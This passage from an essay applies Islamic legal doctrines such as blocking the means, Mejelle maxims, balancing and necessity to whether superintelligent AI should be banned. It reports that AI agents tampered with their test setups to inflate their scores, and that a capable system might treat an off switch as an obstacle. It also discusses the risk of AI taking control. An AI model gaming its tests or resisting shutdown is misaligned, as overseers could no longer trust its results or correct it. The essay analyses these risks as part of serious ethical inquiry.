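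Waiting until release to block a superintelligent AI could be too late. Canadian Muslim Journal's editorial on the AI race reports an example that the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave in Toronto. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) tampered with the setup testing them to inflate their scores. Since this happened during a test, a far more capable system might do serious damage before its makers had decided whether to sell it. A jurist who accepted that possibility would block the training run as well as the release.

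Jurists must also specify the harm they want to prevent. Ibn al-Arabi, a Maliki judge who died in 1148, thought that they should block a means only if it leads to something that a text forbids. He was explaining why a guardian may buy property from an orphan in his care, despite the opportunity to cheat. The Qur'an permits guardians to mix an orphan's property with their own and leaves it to them to be honest (2:220), so suspicion alone is no reason to forbid the purchase.

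Extinction meets Ibn al-Arabi's requirement because the Qur'an forbids killing. A permanent loss of human control in which nobody died probably does not, since no text mentions it. But Kamali cites the twentieth-century Egyptian scholar Abu Zahra, who pointed out that standard Maliki doctrine does not include this requirement. A Maliki could therefore count the loss of control as a harm, though this would be harder to argue than it is for extinction.

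### One, ten and sixty percent

Classical jurists did not define al-Shatibi's degrees numerically. Auda reports that jurists from various schools wanted the harm to be "more probable than not", which is the closest they came to a number, but they disagreed about how to apply this standard. Any percentage in the following example is therefore a modern guess at what they meant.

According to Canadian Muslim Journal, Hinton puts the chance of human extinction at roughly 10 percent if AI development continues unchecked. The table compares that figure with a much lower one and a much higher one.

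| Chance of extinction | Closest degree | Malikis and Hanbalis | Shafi'is and Hanafis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | rare | probably permit | permit |
| 10 percent | arguably frequent | could forbid | probably permit |
| 60 percent | arguably predominant | forbid | probably forbid, but accounts differ |

If the chance of harm is 10 percent, a Maliki or Hanbali would have to decide whether the harm counts as frequent. To argue that it does, he could cite the hadith on women travelling alone, which *The Tenth Source* uses to support the ban on frequent harms. Far fewer than half of those journeys can have gone wrong, so a 10 percent chance could be enough too. Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i would presumably have said that a 10 percent chance is neither knowledge nor strong probability, so the project remains lawful. Their followers could still support a government that restricted it in the public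 interest, as rulers may do with permitted acts.

The 60 percent case should be easier, but modern scholars disagree about what the classical schools held. Al-Shatibi claimed a consensus against selling weapons during a civil war or grapes to a winemaker. Kamali notes that the modern scholars Abu Zahra and Badran attributed the prohibition to Malikis and Hanbalis alone, and Auda writes that the other schools required the harm to be certain. Yet Kamali also reports that Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i allowed credit sales partly because there was no dominant probability of usury, which implies that they would have prohibited the sales if there had been one. Even so, 60 percent might not count as dominant, because jurists who act on a dominant probability treat it as a substitute for knowledge, and 60 percent is only slightly better than even.

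A 1 percent chance of extinction looks rare, and on that label alone every school would permit the project. But according to Auda, al-Shatibi allowed people to sell grapes because the benefit exceeds a harm that seldom happens, and humanity could not recover from extinction the way a town can recover from a few drunkards. *The Tenth Source* also gives selling food that does not normally hurt anyone as an example of rare harm, and food that killed one customer in a hundred would hardly fit that description. A jurist who followed the reason for the permission instead of the label might therefore hesitate even at 1 percent. He would then have to weigh the size of the loss against the benefits, and al-Shatibi's four degrees do not measure the size of a loss.

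Hinton's estimate also covers AI development as a whole, while a mufti often has to rule on one act. Suppose companies carry out ten training runs, each with an independent 1 percent chance of causing extinction. The chance that at least one does so is a little under 10 percent. A mufti asked about each run separately could treat the harm as rare and permit all ten, even though he would forbid the combined risk if a government asked about it. Malik looked at what a kind of act leads to when many people do it, so his approach can probably avoid this problem more easily than one that examines each transaction by itself.

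Frequency is also hard to apply to extinction. Jurists could observe how often credit sales concealed a loan because people made such sales every day. Humanity can go extinct only once, so Hinton's 10 percent reflects how strongly he believes it will happen, not how often it has happened. Jurists do act on well-founded beliefs, but they need a way to decide whose beliefs are well founded.

### What to do when experts disagree

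Auda argues that jurists should not decide questions of fact on their own. For example, he would refer the question of whether a substance intoxicates to specialists, because it is partly scientific. The specialists do not have to be Muslim. Ibn al-Qayyim defended taking medical advice from non-Muslims by pointing out that the Prophet hired a pagan guide for his dangerous journey from Mecca to Medina. Hinton's religious views are therefore no reason to disregard him.

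The difficulty is that the specialists disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has long dismissed the idea that AI will wipe people out. Christiano seems more worried than Hinton. Canadian Muslim Journal reports that he told his Toronto audience an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. He considered the risk of AI seizing control already significant over the following six to twelve months and high over three years. If an AI accident is more likely to kill someone than cancer or heart disease, the chance must be well above 10 percent, though Christiano was speaking of his listeners' deaths and not necessarily of extinction. He also stressed that these were estimates and that people could still prevent the outcome.

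Classical law has some rules for conflicting advice. A traveller who cannot work out the direction of Mecca and gets different answers from two people should follow the one he considers more knowledgeable and trustworthy. That gives a mufti little guidance here, because Hinton and LeCun are about equally distinguished. Jurists also tend to prefer a witness who affirms something over one who denies it, because the first may know something the second has missed. This rule works less well for forecasts than for testimony from a witness who saw a debtor pay, since neither forecaster has seen the event.

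A jurist might do better to consider what each expert stands to gain. Kamali notes that the schools accept a person's testimony against a close relative but not in the relative's favour. By analogy, a scientist with ties to an AI company is more credible when he warns about its products than when he vouches for them. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which is connected to a leading AI company, so his warning is somewhat more credible. The analogy is limited because researchers can also gain attention and funding by warning of danger.

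He should also ask what the experts have observed. A doctor who says that fasting will harm a patient has seen similar patients before, but nobody has seen a superintelligent system. The editorial's closest thing to direct evidence is the tampering in the summer of 2026, which shows that AI agents sometimes interfere with the people and systems checking them. That supports one step in the extinction argument, but it doesn't show that a future system could or would kill everyone. Christiano drew the more modest lesson that a far more capable system might treat an off switch as one more obstacle.

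A jurist could reasonably conclude from this evidence that the danger is serious, but he would struggle to call it predominant. A Maliki or Hanbali could therefore prohibit training superintelligence, while most Shafi'is and Hanafis would lack sufficient grounds. New evidence could quickly change this result in either direction.

Auda proposes placing acts on a continuous scale instead of sorting them into fixed degrees, so that jurists can adjust their judgments as circumstances change. Selling weapons, for example, can be harmful in one war and beneficial in another. The scale suits superintelligence because a jurist would not have to fit a 10 percent chance of harm into a fixed category. But it also lets the jurist's own sympathies influence the ruling more. Auda warns that pessimistic jurists and politically motivated authorities can misuse the principle of blocking the means, which Saudi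 clerics once used to defend a ban on women driving.

### Certainty, doubt and imagined harm

A defender of superintelligence could answer these arguments with two legal maxims, that doubt does not remove certainty and that imagined harm carries no weight. The defender would say it is certain that people may write and run computer programs, while the danger of extinction is doubtful or even imaginary.

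The first maxim can lead to opposite rulings, depending on what a jurist takes as certain. Kamali gives the case of a man who divorces one of his two wives and cannot remember which. Most jurists start from the certainty that he had two valid marriages and conclude that neither woman is divorced. Malikis start from the certainty that he pronounced a divorce and conclude that both women are.

The same move is possible with superintelligence. The defender starts from the certainty that programming is lawful, but a critic can start from the certainty that people are alive and have a right to remain so, and demand that the developer remove any doubt about their safety. The maxim does not determine which starting point is right. Applied strictly, the critic's version would also prohibit driving a car or opening a chemical plant, because both create some doubt about other people's safety.

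The maxim on imagined harm is a bigger threat to the case for a ban. In strict usage, jurists call a belief *zann* if it is more likely true than false, *shakk* if the chances are even, and *wahm* if it is more likely false than true. *Wahm* also means something merely imagined. By these definitions, Hinton's 10 percent estimate is *wahm*, and a literal-minded jurist could use the maxim to dismiss it.

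Malik and Ahmad ibn Hanbal cannot have understood the maxim in this way, because they blocked credit sales whose harm was frequent but not predominant. The Mejelle, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, suggests a better reading. One article states that mere supposition carries no weight. Commentators explain that a court may divide an estate among the known heirs even though another heir could conceivably turn up. But the preceding article gives weight to a possibility that rests on evidence. If a dying man acknowledges a debt to one of his heirs, he may be trying to favour that heir, so the acknowledgement is invalid unless the other heirs confirm it, even if nobody shows that favouritism is probable.

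The argument therefore depends on whether there is any evidence for the danger, and not only on whether its probability exceeds 50 percent. Before there were AI agents, a jurist could have dismissed an uncontrollable machine as fiction. That is harder now that agents have tampered with their own tests and some of the scientists who created the field are alarmed. So the objection defeats a ban based on speculation alone, but not one based on documented behaviour and informed estimates. The Hanafi and Shafi'i demand for strong probability still stands, because a danger can be real without being probable.

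### Engineers, suppliers and Qur'an 5:2

Most people who contribute to superintelligence will never decide whether to build it. They design chips, write code, lend money or supply electricity. The relevant text for them is Qur'an 5:2, which tells believers to help one another in righteousness and piety but not in sin and aggression. *The Tenth Source* uses the verse's wording to explain that jurists block acts that will probably cause harm because allowing them would be helping with sin.

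The verse applies only if there is a sin to assist, so if training a superintelligent system is lawful, supplying the chips for it is lawful too. Muslims who follow different schools could therefore reach different verdicts on the same job. Once something is forbidden, responsibility can extend well beyond the person who commits the act. A well-known hadith curses ten people in connection with wine, including those who press it, carry it, sell it and live on the proceeds.

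Jurists also ask what the helper knows. Al-Nawawi held that selling grapes is forbidden if the seller knows the buyer will make wine from them, and disliked if the seller only suspects it. The leading AI companies announce that they intend to build superintelligence, so their suppliers can easily know this. But al-Nawawi's stricter ruling doesn't clearly apply, because a supplier can only estimate the harm. A winemaker reliably produces wine, whereas an AI company may fail or may build a system that people can control.

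Hanafis have used a different test. Al-Marghinani, a twelfth-century Hanafi from Central Asia, disapproved of selling weapons to rebels during a civil war because a rebel sins with the weapon itself. He saw nothing wrong with selling grape juice to a winemaker, because the juice has to change before anyone can sin with it. Computer chips are more like the weapon, since a dangerous AI system would run on them as the supplier delivered them. A chip maker might claim that they resemble the juice because a company must do a great deal of work before they yield such a system, but that work doesn't change the chips.

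Abu al-Qasim al-Khoei, a leading Twelver Shia *marja* of the twentieth century, read Quran 5:2 more narrowly. He thought it forbids committing a sin jointly, but not every act that makes someone else's sin easier. On his reading, engineers who train a forbidden system together would be joint wrongdoers, while the company that sold them electricity might not be.

A safety engineer's work is especially hard to classify. Her research may reduce the danger, but it may also give the company the confidence to continue. Since blocking the means depends on results rather than motives, her good intentions don't settle whether her work is permissible. A mufti would have to ask whether the project would go ahead without her, and whether it would be more dangerous if it did.

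### Abdelnour's narrower use of the principle

Mohammed Gamal Abdelnour, a theologian at Al-Azhar University and the Oxford Centre for Muslim-Christian Studies, has applied blocking the means to AI in general. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology* (2025) groups the principle with stewardship, ijtihad and unmentioned public interest as concepts that can guide Muslims. He describes it as a preventive tool for finding and restricting the ways AI could cause harm, and his examples are privacy violations, biased algorithms and social manipulation.

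A government can close these pathways without stopping AI, for example by restricting what data a company collects or requiring tests for bias before a bank uses a program to approve loans. Abdelnour also pairs the principle with a duty to pursue benefit, and he wants Muslims to give the good that AI could do in medicine and education at least as much attention as its risks. He warns against alarmism, recommends answering technology with "yes, but", and denies that AI's development is "a threat to be categorically rejected".

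Abdelnour writes mainly about generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text and images. He doesn't discuss extinction or al-Shatibi's degrees of likelihood. He comes closest to discussing catastrophe when he compares al-Khwarizmi, the ninth-century mathematician whose algebra served the Islamic law of inheritance, with Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb. He uses the comparison to show how technical power has outgrown moral purpose. He then turns to the neglect of the humanities, without asking whether a jurist should have blocked the bomb.

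His remedy begins with the individual believer, who should examine why she uses AI and what it does to her heart, which the Qur'an treats as the seat of understanding. He accepts that governments must also regulate AI, but thinks regulation is hollow without this inner reform. This is sensible advice about chatbots, where much of the harm depends on how people use them, but it is much less relevant to a training run that could endanger people who have never used AI.

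Abdelnour's article is therefore evidence that a scholar at Al-Azhar can use blocking the means to support conditions on AI without supporting a ban. It is weaker evidence against a ban on superintelligence, because he argues against rejecting AI as a whole. A jurist could agree with him about chatbots and medical programs and still regard training a superintelligent system as a means to harm that should be blocked.

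## Weighing lost benefits and the risk that others build it first

A jurist who considers superintelligence dangerous still has to ask what people would lose by giving it up, and what would happen if one country gave it up while others went ahead. Jurists handle such conflicts with legal maxims, which are short general rules for deciding cases. The maxims on harm provide a good argument for a ban that every capable country joins, but a weaker one for a single Muslim-majority state abstaining alone, because it would lose a great deal and most of the danger would remain.

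### Five maxims on harm and benefit

The Ottoman Mejelle opens with ninety-nine maxims, which appear in English as Articles 2 to 100 in Fandom's *Al-Majalla al Ahkam al Adaliyyah*. The code is late, but Rabbani, a Hanafi teacher, points out that most of its maxims appear in earlier works, including one by Ibn Nujaym, who died in 1563.

Article 19 comes from a hadith and is usually translated as "no harm and no reciprocal harm". Jurists disagree about how the two harms differ. Muhsin, Amanullah and Zakariyah's *Framework for Harm Elimination in Light of the Islamic Legal Maxims* lists several explanations, including that people may neither start a harm nor return it. If a man destroys his neighbour's property, the neighbour may claim compensation but may not destroy something in return. In a well-known report, Samura ibn Jundab owned a palm tree in another man's garden and disturbed the family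 by coming to tend it. He refused to sell the tree, exchange it or give it away, so the Prophet told the garden's owner to uproot it.

Morocco's highest court used this maxim in a 2012 case summarised by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP 2012). A lower court had let a carpentry workshop stay open if it kept to set hours and did not run all its machines at once. The highest court overturned that decision because proven harm must be removed completely. An opponent of superintelligence could cite this ruling to argue against permitting a dangerous project with conditions, but the workshop's harm had already been proved.

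Article 30 puts repelling harm before gaining benefit. The standard example is Qur'an 2:219, according to which wine and gambling bring people some benefit, but their sin is greater than the benefit. The law bans wine to protect people's minds and families, even though merchants lose the profit from selling it.

Muhsin and colleagues apply Article 30 only where harm and benefit are equal, because taken literally it would let any harm outweigh any benefit, which would rule out surgery. In other cases they let the greater of the two prevail. Their table is less strict, and leaves equal cases to individual choice or suspended judgement. Al-Izz ibn Abd al-Salam, a thirteenth-century Shafi'i, identified sixty-three cases in which the benefit prevails. So an opponent of superintelligence who cites Article 30 must also show that the harm would be at least as great as the benefit.

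Article 26 of the Mejelle allows a private harm in order to prevent a public one. Its example is that the authorities stop an incompetent physician from practising, even though he loses his living. Jurists also let a ruler force a food hoarder to sell at a reasonable price. A ban on superintelligence would similarly impose a loss on a few companies to protect everyone else. The state might owe those companies compensation, since al-Shatibi held that an owner whose land the public takes for a mosque must receive other land or money.

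Under Articles 27 to 29, people should choose the lesser of two harms. In Qur'an 18:79, Khidr, a mysterious teacher whom Moses follows, damages a boat that belongs to poor people so that a king who is seizing every sound vessel will not take it. Jurists also let passengers throw cargo overboard to save a sinking ship, although al-Ghazali would not let them throw a person.

Article 25 limits that reasoning, because a harm may not be removed by a similar harm. If someone threatens to kill a man unless he kills an innocent person, he must refuse, since his life is worth no more than the other person's.

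A remedy should also be no harsher than necessary. Kamali (2006), in *Legal Maxims and Other Genres of Literature in Islamic Jurisprudence*, gives the example of an owner who may not strike a thief with a sword if a blow from a stick would stop him. A government that could prevent superintelligence by restricting the largest training runs would have no reason to close every AI laboratory.

Some jurists deny that maxims are evidence, because they see maxims as summaries of earlier rulings, with exceptions, and any new case might be one of the exceptions. Muhsin and colleagues accept maxims as evidence if a jurist qualified for ijtihad applies them, the case matches the maxim, and no text contradicts the result. Shia jurists disagree about Article 19. According to WikiShia, one reading of the hadith is that uncompensated harm has no place in Islam, which would make it mainly a rule about paying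 for damage.

### The jurisprudence of balancing

When a case involves several benefits and harms, jurists use a broader method called *fiqh al-muwazanat*, the jurisprudence of balancing. Ibn Taymiyya wrote a chapter on conflicts between good and evil deeds, which al-Haj (2025) translated in *Weighing Between Evils and Goods* for a conference of the Assembly of Muslim Jurists of America. Suleiman Hani presented a paper on balancing at the same conference. He later helped apply the method to AI in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026), which the Yaqeen Institute, an American centre for Islamic research, published in June 2026.

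A jurist must first check whether the act is clearly forbidden. If it is, AbuTaleb and colleagues hold that the balancing method does not apply, so the profits of a forbidden trade cannot justify it. Otherwise, the jurist identifies what is in conflict. A school with a limited budget may have to choose between two benefits, such as a tutoring system and a program that preserves Arabic. A government may have to choose between two harms if banning facial recognition would hamper the search for missing children but allowing it would expose minorities to persecution. Most often, one technology brings both benefit and harm, as wine does in Qur'an 2:219.

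The jurist then works through five conditions:

1. He asks which objectives of sharia are at stake and which maxims apply.
2. He determines which legal category the technology belongs to, considering how autonomous and predictable it is and whether its outputs could surprise its programmer.
3. He learns how the technology works and what it does to people in practice.
4. He considers the probable long-term consequences, including whether to block a means to harm.
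5. He sets priorities according to how many people an issue affects, how severe the effects are, how certain they are, and whether there are alternatives.

AbuTaleb and colleagues acknowledge that this list is a modern arrangement of older ideas. They test it on AI systems that issue fatwas. Such systems could help many of the world's 1.9 billion Muslims who have no scholar nearby, and find precedents that a human researcher would miss. But the systems often misjudge the context of a case and bear no responsibility, and people might gradually stop consulting living scholars.

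The paper classifies easier access to fatwas as an improvement to religious life and false guidance as a threat to religion itself, so the harm outweighs the benefit. Scholars also have an alternative, which is to use AI for research but reach the ruling themselves. The paper's conclusion is therefore close to Shawqi Allam's view that AI may assist a mufti but not replace him, though the paper also allows AI to teach established rules.

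AbuTaleb and colleagues conclude that "where harm is credible and far-reaching, restraint is a necessity", whatever the speculative benefits. They apply this to every use of AI but give no ruling on superintelligence. They also want jurists to judge a technology's purpose and design from the beginning, because Muslim scholars were slow to respond to social media and had to deal with its harms afterwards. Both points could support the case for a ban.

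Other parts of the paper point away from a prohibition. It recommends rigorously verifying what AI produces and rejects both naive adoption and categorical refusal. In discussing legal liability, it describes AI as a programmable tool and says that harm results mostly from companies releasing immature systems, "rather than from an inherent inability to constrain the system". That seems reasonable for a chatbot that invents a hadith. But opponents of superintelligence fear that nobody will be able to constrain it, so a jurist would have to investigate this assumption before applying it to superintelligence, as the paper's second and third conditions require.

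The fatwa example is also an easier case than superintelligence. Quicker access to a fatwa is a modest benefit, whereas curing a fatal disease protects life, one of the five essential interests. With superintelligence, both the benefit and the harm would concern necessities and be uncertain. The ruling would have to depend on the size of the harm and whether people could get the benefits another way.

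### One state and its rivals

Suppose that a wealthy Muslim-majority state can either try to build superintelligence or abstain, and that its rivals have the same choice. Suppose too that its jurists think any such project has a serious chance of ending in disaster for everyone. Different maxims then govern the four possible outcomes:

| | Rivals abstain | Rivals build |
|---|---|---|
| **State abstains** | Article 30: all give up the benefits to avoid the harm | Articles 27 to 29: the state has to find the lesser harm |
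| **State builds** | Article 19: the state starts a harm that nobody else was causing | Article 25: the state answers one danger with another like it |

If everyone abstains from building superintelligence, people lose the benefits that only it could have given them, but they avoid the danger altogether. Article 30 favours this kind of exchange unless the benefits are clearly greater than the harm.

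If the state builds superintelligent AI while its rivals abstain, it has little defence. Article 21 makes prohibited things permissible in cases of necessity, but the state cannot plead necessity when there is no rival project to fear. It might argue that a rival could start one later. But under Article 23 a permission ends once the excuse for it disappears, so it would be odd to grant the permission before the excuse exists.

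If everyone builds, the state will probably say that it has chosen the lesser harm, since its own machine is better than an enemy's. Whether this is true depends on what makes superintelligence dangerous. If the danger is that nobody can control it, a second machine does not remove the danger of the first, and Article 25 applies. If people can control it and the danger is that an enemy will use it to dominate them, their own machine could defend them, and the state would have a much better argument under Articles 27 to 29. The jurists in this example have assumed a danger to everyone, so they should reject the state's argument, but jurists who trusted the engineers to control it might accept the argument.

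The hardest outcome for an opponent of superintelligence is that a state alone abstains from building it. Its people are still exposed to a disaster caused by someone else's machine, and if that machine proves controllable, they may come under its owner's power. The state has given up a possible defence and prevented only its own contribution to the danger.

The earlier example of ten training runs, each with a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, shows how small that contribution can be. If the state cancels its one run while the other nine go ahead, the combined risk falls from about 9.6 percent to about 8.6 percent. If all ten stop, it falls to zero. A jurist applying Article 30 compares the harm prevented with the benefit lost. By abstaining alone, the state prevents about a tenth of the harm and loses both the benefits of its own project and some of its security. A joint ban prevents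 all of the harm and leaves no country at a disadvantage to the others.

The numbers are invented, and they may make the case for building look stronger than it is. A rival may be hurrying only because it fears this state's programme, in which case abstaining would lower the risk from the other nine runs too. But abstaining could also raise that risk if rivals saw an opportunity to get further ahead.

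Competition seems to weaken restraint. AbuTaleb and colleagues cite the American AI company Anthropic, which retreated from a unilateral safety commitment in February 2026. A state has more reasons than a company to keep such a commitment, but it also has more to lose if a rival turns hostile.

Lost benefits and the risk that others build superintelligent AI first do not make building it lawful if a jurist has already found it forbidden. Other people's sins do not excuse one's own, and weighing benefits against harms does not apply to a clearly forbidden act. The state would have to prove necessity, and necessity has limits. A man may not kill an innocent person, for example, even to save his own life. The comparison is imperfect because he would certainly kill someone, while the state would only be taking a risk. But the state would be risking the lives of people in every other country,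 who have not agreed to it. Under Article 33 of the Majalla, necessity does not cancel another person's rights, so a starving man who takes bread must still pay for it.

### Preparing strength

The strongest textual argument for building superintelligent AI is Qur'an 8:60, which tells believers to prepare against their enemies "whatever force and war mounts you are able to muster". The verse says this will frighten enemies they know about and others they do not. The Prophet said that force meant archery, and jurists have long extended the term to newer weapons.

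A supporter of superintelligence can argue that it fits the verse better than any earlier weapon. A state that had it could break codes, design weapons and outplan any general, while a state without it might be unable to defend itself. Preparing for defence is a collective duty, so leaders who declined to build it would fail everyone they govern. Much of the Muslim world came under colonial rule when European armies had better weapons and organisation, and a gap in intelligence could be wider and last longer than any gap in artillery. Muhsin and colleagues also derive from this verse the maxim that people should avert harm as far as possible (Article 31). So a supporter can claim that the duty to prevent harm, which opponents rely on, is also a reason to build.

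This argument is powerful if the state would control what it built, but a state that built a machine it did not control would not have mustered any force. The war mounts in the verse are horses kept tethered and ready, and a horse that nobody can ride or restrain is no use to an army. The wording alone cannot settle the matter, but the purpose of the verse is to deter enemies, and a machine that threatened its owners as much as their enemies would serve that purpose badly.

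Nuclear weapons are a harder comparison. Pakistan built them, while Ali Khamenei, as Iran's Supreme Leader, declared them forbidden, so the duty to prepare has not produced agreement even about an existing weapon. A supporter of building superintelligence could point out that nuclear weapons endanger everyone and that Pakistan's have arguably deterred attack. But a warhead stays where it is until someone launches it, whereas superintelligence could become dangerous during training, before the state had made any threat or decided to use it.

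Self-defence also has limits in al-Shatibi's classification of lawful acts that hurt others, which Muhsin and colleagues summarise. A person who means no harm and acts to protect himself may harm a private party but not the general public. A state that endangered all of humanity to protect itself from one enemy would seem to break this rule.

The verses around 8:60 make a joint ban easier to defend. Under 8:61, the Prophet is to incline to peace if the enemy does, so an enemy's offer to stop building would deserve a serious answer. Under 8:58, if he fears treachery from a treaty partner, he is to renounce the treaty openly. A state could therefore join a ban and still leave it if inspectors found a secret project. The ban would need good inspection, because otherwise a state that kept its word could be the only one abstaining and not know it.

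### Dependence on foreign systems

The fear of falling behind concerns dependence as well as weapons. AbuTaleb and colleagues observe that a few mostly American companies dominate the training of the largest models. These models work less well in Arabic, Urdu, Farsi and Malay, and they carry Western and often secular assumptions. The paper warns of a new form of colonial dependence, in which Muslims use systems whose design they cannot influence. It compares this problem to the spread of forged hadiths, which early Muslims countered by developing their own methods for checking who had transmitted each report.

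Superintelligence would make this dependence much worse. If one foreign company's system taught children, advised ministers and discovered every new medicine, the company or its government could threaten to withdraw it. A country that had abstained from building superintelligence on religious grounds might end up obeying people who did not share its religion. A supporter of this argument could cite Qur'an 4:141, according to which God will not give disbelievers a way over believers. Some jurists use the verse against agreements that put Muslims under foreign domination.

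But the paper's remedy is much more modest than superintelligence. It recommends regional cloud networks, computing clusters in Muslim-majority countries, and models trained on carefully chosen data. A state could do all of this under a ban and would have better Arabic models as a result. If it were the only state to abstain from superintelligence, these models would protect its language and schools but might not protect it from a foreign superintelligence. The argument from dependence is therefore a good reason to build limited systems at home and seek a joint ban, and a weaker reason to race to build superintelligence.

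The Gulf states have so far combined local projects with large investments abroad. In February 2026 Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced that it had invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI. The United Arab Emirates is hosting Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

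These deals give the two states a share in frontier AI without making them independent. The laboratories and the most important chips are American, and the chips need export approval from Washington. Owning minority stakes and the buildings that house the computers does not let the two states shut down a dangerous training run or control the software.

Most Muslim-majority states would change little by abstaining from superintelligence, because they were never going to build it. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have some influence, though, because they could refuse to finance or host it, or offer their capital and electricity only to companies that supported a joint ban. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's first condition for AI already covers funding as well as development. Other investors would probably replace some of their capital, so withholding it would help the two states bargain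 for a ban more than impose one.

### Whether narrower tools would be enough

The benefits lost to a ban depend on what people could still do under it. AbuTaleb and colleagues include the availability of alternatives among their priorities, and it helped decide the result in the fatwa case. If more limited AI can deliver most of the benefits expected from superintelligence, a jurist applying Article 30 has much less benefit to weigh against the harm.

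There is good evidence that narrow AI can deliver large benefits. AlphaFold, which does little except predict protein shapes, has helped biologists around the world and won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AbuTaleb and colleagues mention a system that detects prostate cancer on scans better than radiologists, and tutoring programs that adapt to each pupil. They also describe a study in which o1-preview, an OpenAI model, outperformed doctors at diagnosis. That model was not narrow, since it could also write poems and computer code, but it was far from superintelligent. A ban on superintelligence would still allow models like this, so it would not leave people with only specialised tools.

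A supporter of superintelligence could reply that these examples don't show limited systems are enough. Such systems have not cured Alzheimer's disease or most cancers, and perhaps only a superintelligent one could. People would then die because of each year of delay, and a jurist who counts possible deaths from superintelligence has to count these as well. This seems to be the best argument against a joint ban, and it is hard to answer directly because nobody can show in advance what limited tools will never achieve.

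However, the cures would come only if people could control the machine well enough to direct it towards medicine. Doubts about control therefore reduce the expected benefit as well as increasing the expected harm. Limited systems offer smaller but much more certain benefits, and researchers can test each one on its own task before a hospital uses it. They can also do harm, for instance if someone uses a drug-design program to design poisons, but a government can restrict such a program without giving up the others.

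A jurist could reasonably conclude that limited AI would provide most of the benefits otherwise lost under a joint ban on superintelligence. It would help much less if one state abstained alone. That state could still use limited AI to treat patients and teach children, but its greatest worry would be a rival with superintelligence, and medical and teaching tools would not protect it from that rival.

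## Whether a prohibition would be permanent

A country asked to join a joint ban on superintelligent AI would want to know how long it would last. That depends on why jurists imposed it. If they did so because superintelligence is dangerous, the ban would end when the danger did, but better safety engineering would not end a ban imposed because superintelligence would usurp a trust that God gave to people. In practice, governments have sometimes dropped bans when their interests changed, whether or not the original reason still held.

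### Forbidden in itself or for another reason

Jurists distinguish acts that are forbidden in themselves, such as theft, murder and eating carrion, from acts that are forbidden because of something else. Selling a carpet is normally lawful, but Qur'an 62:9 tells believers to leave their trade when they hear the call to the Friday prayer. A sale at that time is forbidden because it keeps people from praying, and it becomes lawful again once the prayer is over.

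Whether an act is forbidden in itself or for another reason affects which excuses count. Only necessity excuses an act forbidden in itself, as when a starving person eats carrion. A lesser need is enough for an act forbidden for another reason. For example, jurists let a doctor examine parts of a patient's body that strangers may not normally see, even if the illness is not life-threatening.

Under the doctrine of blocking the means, jurists prohibit an act because of the harm it could lead to, not because it is wrong in itself. The extinction argument against superintelligence is of this kind, since nobody claims that running a very capable program would be wrong if it were certain to hurt no one.

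The argument from the trust is instead against handing human government to something that cannot answer to God. A jurist who accepts the argument could call that act forbidden in itself, even if the machine were harmless. The machine would also not become responsible with time. Muslims believe that revelation ended with Muhammad, so they expect no new verse to give machines religious duties like those of the jinn.

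People could build a superintelligent system without putting it in charge. If a jurist banned building one only because it was a means to surrendering power, the jurist would have to lift that ban if people found a reliable way to keep making decisions themselves, but the ban on surrendering power would remain.

### When the cause of a ruling disappears

According to a well-known maxim, a ruling applies when, and only when, its cause is present, meaning the feature of the case on which it rests. Wine is forbidden because it intoxicates, so it becomes lawful if it turns to vinegar. The Prophet once told people not to keep the meat of their sacrifices for more than three days. He later let them store it, and explained that he had forbidden this only because hungry visitors had come to Medina. Al-Qurtubi, the thirteenth-century commentator, concluded that the restriction would return if hungry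 people arrived again and the townspeople had nothing else to give them.

A ban based on danger would likewise end if scientists learned to control superintelligence, and would return if their methods failed to control a later design.

But the cause of a ruling can differ from the reason behind it. A traveller may postpone the Ramadan fast because travel is tiring, but jurists treat the journey as the cause because it is easy to identify, while tiredness is hard to measure consistently. A passenger who sleeps through a comfortable flight may therefore postpone the fast, but a bricklayer normally has to begin the day fasting even if his work tires him.

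Danger is hard to measure, so a jurist might tie a ban on superintelligence to something easier to check. A ban based on the makers' inability to correct the system or shut it down would end once they could do both. A ban based on a level of capability would never end, because every superintelligent system would reach that level by definition. The makers' inability to control the system seems the better basis, since capability alone does not explain why the system would be dangerous.

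Hanafis allow people to turn wine into vinegar deliberately, but Shafi'is and Hanbalis generally do not. They cite a hadith in which the Prophet forbade his companion Abu Talha to make vinegar from wine that some orphans had inherited. By analogy, a developer might not be allowed to build a dangerous system in order to make it safe. He would first have to develop his methods of control on weaker systems, then persuade others that the methods would still work on a much stronger one.

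Anyone who wanted a prohibition lifted would have the burden of proof. The presumption of continuity favors developers as long as AI is permitted, but it would favor the ban once jurists had prohibited superintelligence.

A prohibition can also have two causes. If a man is fasting in Ramadan and has also entered the consecrated state for a pilgrimage, he is forbidden sex for two separate reasons, and sunset removes only one of them. If jurists prohibited superintelligence because of both danger and the trust, solving the control problem would leave the second reason in place.

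### Permission for a greater benefit

Ibn al-Qayyim, who collected the ninety-nine proofs for blocking the means, also held that whatever the law forbids only as a means to wrongdoing becomes permissible for a greater benefit. He used this to explain why the Prophet let two companions with an itch wear silk, normally forbidden to men. Exchanging fresh dates for dried ones is usually forbidden because it can lead to interest, but the Prophet allowed it in limited quantities so that people who had dried dates but no money could eat fresh ones. Ibn al-Qayyim contrasted this with charging a debtor more for extra time, which he considered forbidden in itself and so not subject to such exceptions.

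Under his rule, a ban based on danger could also end if the benefit became greater than the risk. For example, if a new plague were killing most of the people it infected, and scientists had good reason to think only a superintelligent system could find a cure in time, a jurist could permit the system while it was still dangerous.

Developers could claim that the benefit is already greater. They would need more than the hope of curing cancer, because the jurists would have weighed that hope when they imposed the ban. Ibn al-Qayyim's examples are also small and limited. The Prophet capped the amount of dates, and a man can take off the silk once his itch has gone. A superintelligent system built to stop a plague might remain after the plague ended.

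This matters even more for a ban on putting a machine in charge. A starving person may eat carrion only until the danger of starvation has passed. If people gave a machine power over them in an emergency and could not take it back, the machine would still rule after necessity had stopped justifying it. Necessity could therefore justify, at most, a transfer of power that people could reverse.

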